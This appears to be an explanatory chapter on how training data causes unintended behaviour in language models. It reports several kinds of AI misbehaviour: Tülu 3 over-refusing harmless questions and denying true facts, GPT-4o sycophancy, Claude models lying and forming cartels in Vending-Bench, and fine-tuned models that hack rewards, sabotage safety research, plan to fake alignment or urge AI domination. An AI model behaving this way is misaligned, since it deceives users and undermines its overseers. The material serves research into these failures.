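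More data can also make an outcome more reliable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained a language model 80 times on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, each time after replacing its last layers with random weights. When 5% of the data were questions, almost every copy with 0.5 billion weights failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group that had learned the format and a group that had not. Above 20%, all of them learned it. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned it reliably at 10%. When copies split this way, the average score describes neither group well, and a single run shows only one of them.

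Larger models and more data do not always reduce the variation between training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was the same. At three billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that a preparatory training stage affected most abilities consistently across three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. In the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT, which was larger than ResNet-50 and trained on far more data, varied less than ResNet-50 between runs on pixelated pictures but more when the contrast changed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found only a weak correlation of −0.25 between the amount of fine-tuning data for a task and the variation between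 seeds.

Lower variation can also mean that a model acquires an unwanted behaviour in every run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. If side effects follow the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions, a dataset that causes harm in one run out of five on a small model could cause it in every run on a larger one.

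## How do accidents of dataset assembly change language models?

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose. One might contain programming exercises, another refusals of dangerous requests, and a third questions about who made the model. Murray and colleagues call these datasets chunks, and they use "chunky post-training" to mean models learning accidental patterns that arise when developers combine them.

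The combined data can contain a correlation that is missing from every part. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 programming questions, and a fifth of them use the word "elucidate". All the answers contain code, so within this dataset the word is no help in predicting the answer. A second dataset has 90,000 everyday questions. One in a thousand uses the word, and none of the answers contain code, so the word is no help there either. In the combined data, however, the share of "elucidate" questions that get code is

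$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.2}{10{,}000 \times 0.2 + 90{,}000 \times 0.001} = \frac{2{,}000}{2{,}090} \approx 96\%,$$

while only 10% of all questions do. Someone who checked each dataset separately could not find this correlation, because it comes from the difference between the two. The hospital shortcut in the chest X-rays arose in the same way.

The model doesn't need the word when a question plainly asks for a program, but the word matters when the request is less clear. Post-training data give little guidance in unclear cases because, as Murray and colleagues point out, they show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

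Researchers studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. The fine-tuning stage used about 940,000 prompts. The researchers used one tool, SURF, to search for faults and another, TURF, to trace them to the data. They retrained models on altered data for only two of the faults, so the evidence that the data caused the others is less direct.

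### Rejecting true facts

CoCoNot, one of the datasets used to train Tülu 3, has about 11,000 prompts that train the model to contradict users who are wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent. For instance, one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answer is that he didn't. The purpose is sensible and the answers are correct, but the trained model also denied real inventions when a question had this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

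Two rules fit those 250 examples. The model could check whether the person really invented the thing, or reject every question of the form "When did X invent Y?". It could apply the second rule using only the wording, without a separate fact about each inventor. In the earlier model with two cues, the easy cue stayed dominant as long as no training example contradicted it, and none of these 250 examples contradicts the second rule.

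To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues varied the number of false-invention examples in the training data and added different numbers of examples about real inventions, with answers that accepted the premise. Models were less likely to reject true facts when trained on fewer false inventions or more real ones. They still rejected over 90% of false claims in all cases, so both changes largely preserved the behaviour the developers wanted.

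The researchers then repeated part of the experiment without the rest of CoCoNot, and the models rejected fewer true facts in general. The other prompts in CoCoNot had apparently made the models more willing to contradict people about anything, and the invention questions gave them a particular occasion to do so. Deleting only the 250 examples would therefore have left some of the problem in place.

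Adding good examples helped here, although Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make a flaw much stronger. The results probably differ because of what separated the good examples from the bad ones in each case. The questions about real and false inventions have the same wording, so the model has to use the facts to tell them apart. In the experiment with lists of numbers, the clean examples differed from the flawed ones in the user's name, and the name became a trigger for the flaw. If all the added questions about real inventions had been unusually long, the model might have learned to accept long questions and reject short ones.

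### A phrase learned from 100,000 examples

The other fault the researchers tested by retraining is harmless. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 of its training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems in the data have answers that include the phrase.

Murray and colleagues varied how many of these examples, and how many copies with the phrase removed, they included in the fine-tuning data. Models that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. Models trained on a mixture used the phrase more or less often depending on the proportions. This is the pattern expected from label noise, since nothing in a problem indicates whether the phrase will follow.

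The training data contained about 400 times as many examples of this phrase as of the rejected inventions, yet the model learned both. The invention questions presumably had an effect because few other examples resembled them. If so, their share of all the examples, about one in 3,800, mattered less than their share of the questions with the same wording.

### Adding a cue to the test questions

The researchers studied two further faults by changing the questions they put to the finished model, not the training data. In the first, which concerns mathematics, Tülu 3 sometimes writes a program and then invents the result, even though it cannot run programs.

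The likely source is NuminaMath, which makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. About two thirds of its answers (65%) use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's questions, compared with 0.07% of questions in the other mathematics datasets. These figures imply that about 14,700 NuminaMath questions contain LaTeX. The other datasets would add only about 600 more, even if all the remaining fine-tuning data were mathematics. At least 96% of the mathematics questions with LaTeX therefore come from NuminaMath, where most answers use SymPy.

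Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another collection without changing their meaning, for example by marking ordinary numbers as formulas. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the SymPy results it invented were often wrong. The model still had this habit after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in mathematics. This surprised the researchers, since such training should discourage a method that often fails.

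The second fault affects reasoning. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting information from a text. These exercises use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and many ask for a plain yes or no. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3 still used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering in one word instead of working through the problem, and its accuracy dropped by 14%.

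The same change hardly affected Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, so the new style had not made the questions harder in general. But Qwen2-7B also differs from Tülu 3 in its pretraining, and Llama 3.1 might already have tended to answer briefly in this format. Retraining Tülu 3 without the extraction exercises would show whether they caused the brief answers. The SymPy case lacks a similar test, but a tendency from pretraining is a less plausible explanation there because the data contain such a specific combination of notation and method.

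Both results are reasons to be cautious about test scores. A standard test uses one style of question throughout. If that style happens to match an extraction exercise, a model may score badly on logic problems it could have solved. If it matches a good set of worked solutions, the model may look better than it is.

### Faults matched to the training data

In other cases, the evidence is a resemblance between a fault and a group of training examples.

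When a question about language uses elaborate vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes answers with a program. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. The proportions in the invented example of the two datasets are thus close to the real ones.

The model also sometimes says that Ai2 created other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. It had probably seen the right answer, because Anthropic announced Claude nine months before the cutoff of Llama 3.1's pretraining data. But the fine-tuning data contain only 220 prompts about identity, about one in 4,300, and all of them are about the model itself. They were meant to teach it that Ai2 created it, but a model can also get them all right by answering "Ai2" to any question about who made an AI.

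The data also include several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, presumably written to teach the model to protect confidential information. Tülu 3 instead refused a range of harmless questions about the phone, which had been on sale since 2021. Murray and colleagues found the source by searching the data for the phone's name. Keyword search works when the cue is a rare name, but nobody would think to search for "elucidate" when a model produces unwanted code.

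Some training examples were bad. In one, the question is how to awaken a child's passion for reading, and the answer is a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". There are many like it, and Tülu 3 answers some simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time. These examples are enough to explain the behavior without any combination of datasets, and anyone who read them would have noticed the problem.

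### Later training, larger models and longer conversations

Tülu 3's developers released copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training. Researchers used these to follow three learned habits in the version with eight billion weights. One was a tendency to give much shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian than in English. Asked in English how many planets there are, the model listed them all and added a remark about Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the habits and weakened others but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

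Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest followed the accidental correlations most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them.

Earlier conversation had a stronger effect. Tülu 3 rejected facts about real inventions less often when the researchers placed other questions and answers before the question. This was true even when the earlier answers rejected false inventions, which one might expect to encourage more rejections. The invention questions in the training data stand alone, so the model may have learned to associate rejection with both the wording and the absence of earlier conversation. A test that uses single questions could therefore exaggerate a fault that is rare in long conversations, or miss one that appears only in them. Murray and colleagues did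 not test for faults of the latter kind.

### Simple sums and Claude Haiku 4.5

Commercial models have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check the data behind them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 5+8=13 as the correct version. It did the same for most small sums. Murray and colleagues asked about one sum in many different ways, 20 times each, and some of the results were as follows:

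| Question | Answers that began by denying the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

The model had the right answer, since it gave that answer in the same reply. The denial depended on the wording, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in which wordings caused it. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same fault, though less consistently.

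This looks very much like Tülu 3's rejection of true facts, and training the model to reject false premises could have caused it. But the same behaviour can have other causes, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is responsible without the training data. The fault may also be less common in ordinary use than these numbers suggest. Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. When the researchers added the published system prompts for Claude models, faults of this general kind became much rarer but did not disappear.

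### The flattering GPT-4o

Developers can investigate such changes in their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

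On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the company often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

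An invented example shows how two changes can each be safe alone and harmful together. Suppose an answer's total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{users}},$$

where $w$ is the weight given to user feedback. The main signal gives 0.8 to a candid answer and 0.6 to a flattering one. Users prefer the flattery, so their feedback gives 0.5 to the candid answer and 0.9 to the other.

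| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.1. Each team, testing its change alone, will find that candid answers still score higher. With both changes, flattering answers score higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery. The switch happens at a weight of one third, and a very small change near that point can reverse the outcome. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, so it is unclear how close they were to such a point.

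OpenAI's tests before release had the same bias as the training. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks had also helped determine the reward in training, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well. This was a kind of in-distribution test, even though it used real people. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

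Restoring the old version confirms that the update caused the sycophancy, but not which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's explanation involving the thumbs-up reward is plausible, since people often like to hear that they are right, but the company reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without that reward. It also had no evidence that memory made sycophancy more common in general, although it had seen memory make some cases worse.

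### Goblins

OpenAI investigated a stranger habit more thoroughly. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single goblin in an answer could be charming, so the company was not especially alarmed at first.

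After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and an analysis connected them with an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response of all other settings. Its instructions included using playful language, which explains some of the difference but not why the mentions were increasing.

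OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. If the words had made no difference to the reward, this would have happened in about half of them. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they happened to occur in the kind of answer that the reward favoured, just as LaTeX happened to occur in a certain kind of mathematics problem.

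The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning data, so once the reward had made goblins more common in the answers, they became more common in the data too, and further training on that data made the model more likely to mention them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

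OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex, its programming assistant.

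This diagnosis has better support than the one for GPT-4o, because the researchers identified a particular reward, measured how much it favored the habit and watched the habit spread during training. But they did not report training the same model with and without the reward, and it is unclear how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reward and how much from reused answers.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

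The most serious of these cases is the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic traced partly to training in business skills. According to the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, this training also covered resistance to hostile agents, and Anthropic left it out when training the new model.

The explanation appears beside the results of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs, the testing company that developed the simulation, had seen Opus 4.7 and some other Claude models lie about paying refunds, form price cartels and use their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that price fixing was the only one of these behaviors the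 new model showed, and that it did so less often.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. With the most computation allowed for reasoning, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the model being easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. The removed training therefore probably had benefits, and Anthropic was working on a way to teach business skills without the dishonesty.

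The missing training may not explain the whole difference in earnings. Opus 4.8 earned $5,787 at a lower reasoning setting, nearly twice what it earned at the higher one, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and lost more information.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ in other ways too, so comparing them is not a controlled retraining experiment. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most measures in Anthropic's tests, which cover many situations besides business. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but other improvements in training could have had the same effect. The explanation also covers only Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 had behaved deceptively in the simulation too.

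The problem returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price. In related business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Either these models had some similar training, or a model can learn to deceive in business from other sources.

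It is also unclear whether example answers or rewards caused the fault. Anthropic discusses the case as a problem with training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises for rewards. If an environment rewards profit and a lie gets a better price, reinforcement learning will make lying more likely even though no example recommends it. Anthropic later said that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that the most worrying behaviours remained difficult to find before release. The company would have to compare two versions of Opus 4.7 that differ only in the business training to measure that training's effect, and the model's system card gives no figures from such a comparison.

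## Why can narrow training data change behaviour in unrelated areas?

Most of Tülu 3's faults appeared on questions that resembled the training examples in wording or format. The business training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest seems to have had a wider effect. Researchers have also produced wide effects on purpose. They fine-tune one model on a narrow kind of unusual data and a control model on similar data without the unusual feature, then ask both models about unrelated topics.

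### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

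The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with human values) 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave users dangerous advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

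Control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code alone was not enough. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not either. They helped users do harm when asked, whereas the insecure-code models usually refused such requests but gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation. Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. This also prevented broad misalignment.

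The effect can also occur in a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. When the researchers fine-tuned one on the same insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a web-programming task. It gave misaligned answers more often than the corresponding assistant did in the same setting. The exact rates are uncertain, because a web page that displays "join my cult" counts as both insecure code and a misaligned message.

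### Wrong advice and old bird names

Training data without code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer from any of the eight areas caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.

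Language models generated most of these datasets, and the evidence from human writing is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human data, they found broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect in such experiments may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training.

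Narrow training data can change unrelated behaviour even when the data is not wrong or harmful in any ordinary sense. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes through these examples, the model gave the number of US states as 38 and described the telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers call this weird generalisation and regard emergent misalignment as a special case of it.

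A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food, began to take Israel's side on political questions. A third, trained on ninety biographical details that matched Hitler's life, each harmless by itself, adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

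### Learning to cheat

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect in realistic reinforcement learning. A model that earns rewards for passing automatic tests may learn to pass them by cheating instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. After Anthropic's model learned to do this on programming tasks, it also sabotaged AI safety research. In half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims.

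The researchers then added a line to the training prompts that invited the model to cheat. The model still cheated, but in other areas it misbehaved no more than a model that had never learned to cheat. It worked just as well to tell the model only that the task was to make the grading script pass. Anthropic has begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, when training Claude.

Wang and colleagues found that learning to cheat had a narrower effect on their model. It deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned by their strict definition, which requires malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Whether a result counts as emergent misalignment can depend on the definition used.

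### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Where the effect should appear | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Training selects a persona that the model already contains | Wherever that kind of character would behave differently | A context in which a good character would give the same answers |
| A general change is easier to learn than a narrow one | Everywhere, unless the training data penalise it | Good answers in other areas |
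| The effect spreads by similarity | Mostly on prompts that resemble the training prompts | Training prompts unlike those in later use |

### A persona from pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the persona explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the next word of a novel or an online argument, a model has to predict how its characters behave, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of people. Post-training then makes the model usually speak as one of these characters, the helpful assistant. To predict the effect of a further training example, we should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. A programmer who secretly adds security holes to code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the assistant more like that kind of person.

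The result of one experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues is hard to explain unless the model used knowledge from pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. Neither the year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

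Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into features that are each active in only a few contexts. Their method had four steps:

1. Measure 2.1 million features on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose activity increased most.
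3. Add each feature artificially to the original model's activations, which is called steering, and see whether the model becomes misaligned.
4. Subtract the most effective features from the fine-tuned models and see whether they recover.

Ten features passed these tests. The strongest was most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than an example answer, so the researchers take this result as a sign that training activated something already present in the model.

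In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature raised a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%, or brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. To find the likely origin of these features, they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Developers can also use related directions in activation space, called persona vectors, to help screen training data.

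However, the features produce different kinds of bad behaviour rather than a single evil character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. None of the fine-tuned models matched the behaviour produced by any single feature.

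Wang and colleagues also tested how much wrong data the effect needs by mixing right and wrong answers in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the programs (4,500) were insecure. The persona explanation can account for a high threshold, since each good answer is evidence of a good character. But the threshold may also depend on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, discussed earlier, 20% insecure code was enough when the instructions set up a coding task, although the rest of that dataset was ordinary conversation rather than secure code.

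### Why the change does not stay narrow

A model could fit the bird data by using old names for birds and staying modern in everything else. Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain in terms of probability why this does not happen. Let $D$ be the bird data, and compare a modern speaker with a 19th-century one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are

$$\frac{P(\text{old}\mid D)}{P(\text{modern}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{old})}{P(D\mid \text{modern})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{modern})}.$$

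Suppose a 19th-century speaker gives an outdated name half the time and a modern speaker does so 1% of the time. Each example of an outdated name multiplies the odds that the speaker is from the 19th century by 50, so three examples multiply them by 125,000. With 208 examples, we can practically rule out a modern speaker.

The 19th-century speaker and a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds predict the data equally well. Each example therefore multiplies the odds between them by 1, and even a million bird names would not change those odds. The outcome depends on the last factor, how plausible each speaker was before fine-tuning. Pretraining texts contain many 19th-century speakers, and probably none who are old-fashioned only when naming birds.

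Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, so this explanation also needs an account of what happens in the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, research led by Anna Soligo showed that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and that models reach it more efficiently. Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite a related test with harmful medical advice, in which a model needed larger weights to learn the narrow behaviour as well as it learned the broad one.

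A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activations for a prompt consist of three numbers, which measure how far it asks for advice, concerns medicine and concerns another subject. A medical question has activations $(3, 1, 0)$, and a question about careers has $(3, 0, 1)$. Fine-tuning adds weights $w$, and the product $w\cdot h$ is the push towards harmful answers on a prompt with activations $h$. The training data demand a push of 10 on medical questions:

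| Added weights | Size of weights | Push on medical questions | Push on career questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1, 0)$ | 3.2 | 10 | 9 |
| $(0, 10, 0)$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the weights start at zero and the training data contains only medical questions, every step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of $(3, 1, 0)$, so training reaches the first solution. The narrow solution needs weights about three times as large, and nothing in the data favours it. Adding good answers to career questions would increase the loss of the first solution, just as counterexamples weakened the shortcut in the earlier model with two cues.

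Experiments on real models only partly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' search for a better-behaved solution at a similar training loss, described earlier, found no strong example. In most of their runs, misalignment also increased steadily as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. But when Betley, Warncke and colleagues tested a model every ten training steps, it began to learn insecure coding before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. Because the two changes do not progress together, simply stopping training early is unlikely to leave a model with only the narrow skill.

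### Spreading by similarity

In the linear model, the push on a new prompt depends on how similar its activations are to those of the training prompts. A programming task with activations $(1, 0, 3)$ would get a push of only 3 from the first solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity also largely determines where emergent misalignment appears in real models.

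They measure similarity before any fine-tuning. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in a middle layer of the original model at the last token of prompt $x$, and let $\mu$ be the average of these activations over all training prompts. The distance of a prompt from the training data is

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot \mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mu\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if $h(x)$ and $\mu$ point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In the linear model, the career question has a distance of 0.1 from the medical questions, and the programming task has a distance of 0.7.

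The researchers took 822 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and had another model rate how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. They then computed the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness across the groups, which would be −1 if harmfulness always fell as distance grew. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

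This is a strong result, but the number somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between prompts, and Li and colleagues report the best layer for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues used a different method to predict scores for individual questions from a model's activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. The result is also harder to interpret because open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to be closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, though not for insecure code.

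To test the effect of format, Li and colleagues rewrote the training data without changing its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a function that returns the same advice, and turned insecure code into recommendations. For every model and dataset they tested, data written as code caused less misalignment than the same content written as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%. The similarity explanation predicts this result, because ordinary questions to a chatbot resemble requests for advice more than they resemble programming tasks.

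Betley, Warncke and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When they asked for answers in the form of Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected. They also instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and fine-tuned new models on the results, leaving out the instruction. These models were most misaligned when the test questions imitated the format of the number tasks. Unlike the data in subliminal learning, the numbers often had bad associations that a reader could notice, such as 666.

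Li and colleagues also questioned whether all emergent misalignment uses the same internal mechanism. Earlier work had extracted a direction in activation space from each misaligned model and found that the directions from different datasets were nearly the same. Li and colleagues compared a wider range of datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Model | Datasets | Average similarity |
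|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

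The unpopular tastes are harmless preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The directions are similar only when the datasets share a conversational format. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo-3.1-32B gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. A developer who tried to suppress misalignment with a direction taken from another dataset could therefore make it worse.

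### The case for personas

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a generally evil persona. Without fine-tuning, they instructed four models to be evil or showed them eight evil answers. If fine-tuning worked in the same way as these prompts, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data should have been similar in all cases. It averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the evil instruction and +0.43 with the evil answers. But the correlation varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, it was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B, almost the same as Olmo's value after fine-tuning.

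The controls provide the strongest objection to the similarity explanation. Li and colleagues' distance depends only on the prompts, so correct and incorrect answers to the same medical questions give exactly the same distances, yet only the incorrect answers cause broad misalignment. The distance therefore cannot identify harmful data, though it can predict where the effect will be strongest once we know that the data are harmful.

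The persona explanation also accounts for cases where the requests in the training data change but the answers do not. Insecure code doesn't suggest malice if the user asked for it, and cheating doesn't suggest dishonesty if the instructions invite it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. A supporter of the similarity explanation could answer that the altered requests move the training prompts away from ordinary conversation in activation space. Li and colleagues did not test this, but anyone with the two sets of prompts could compute the distances.

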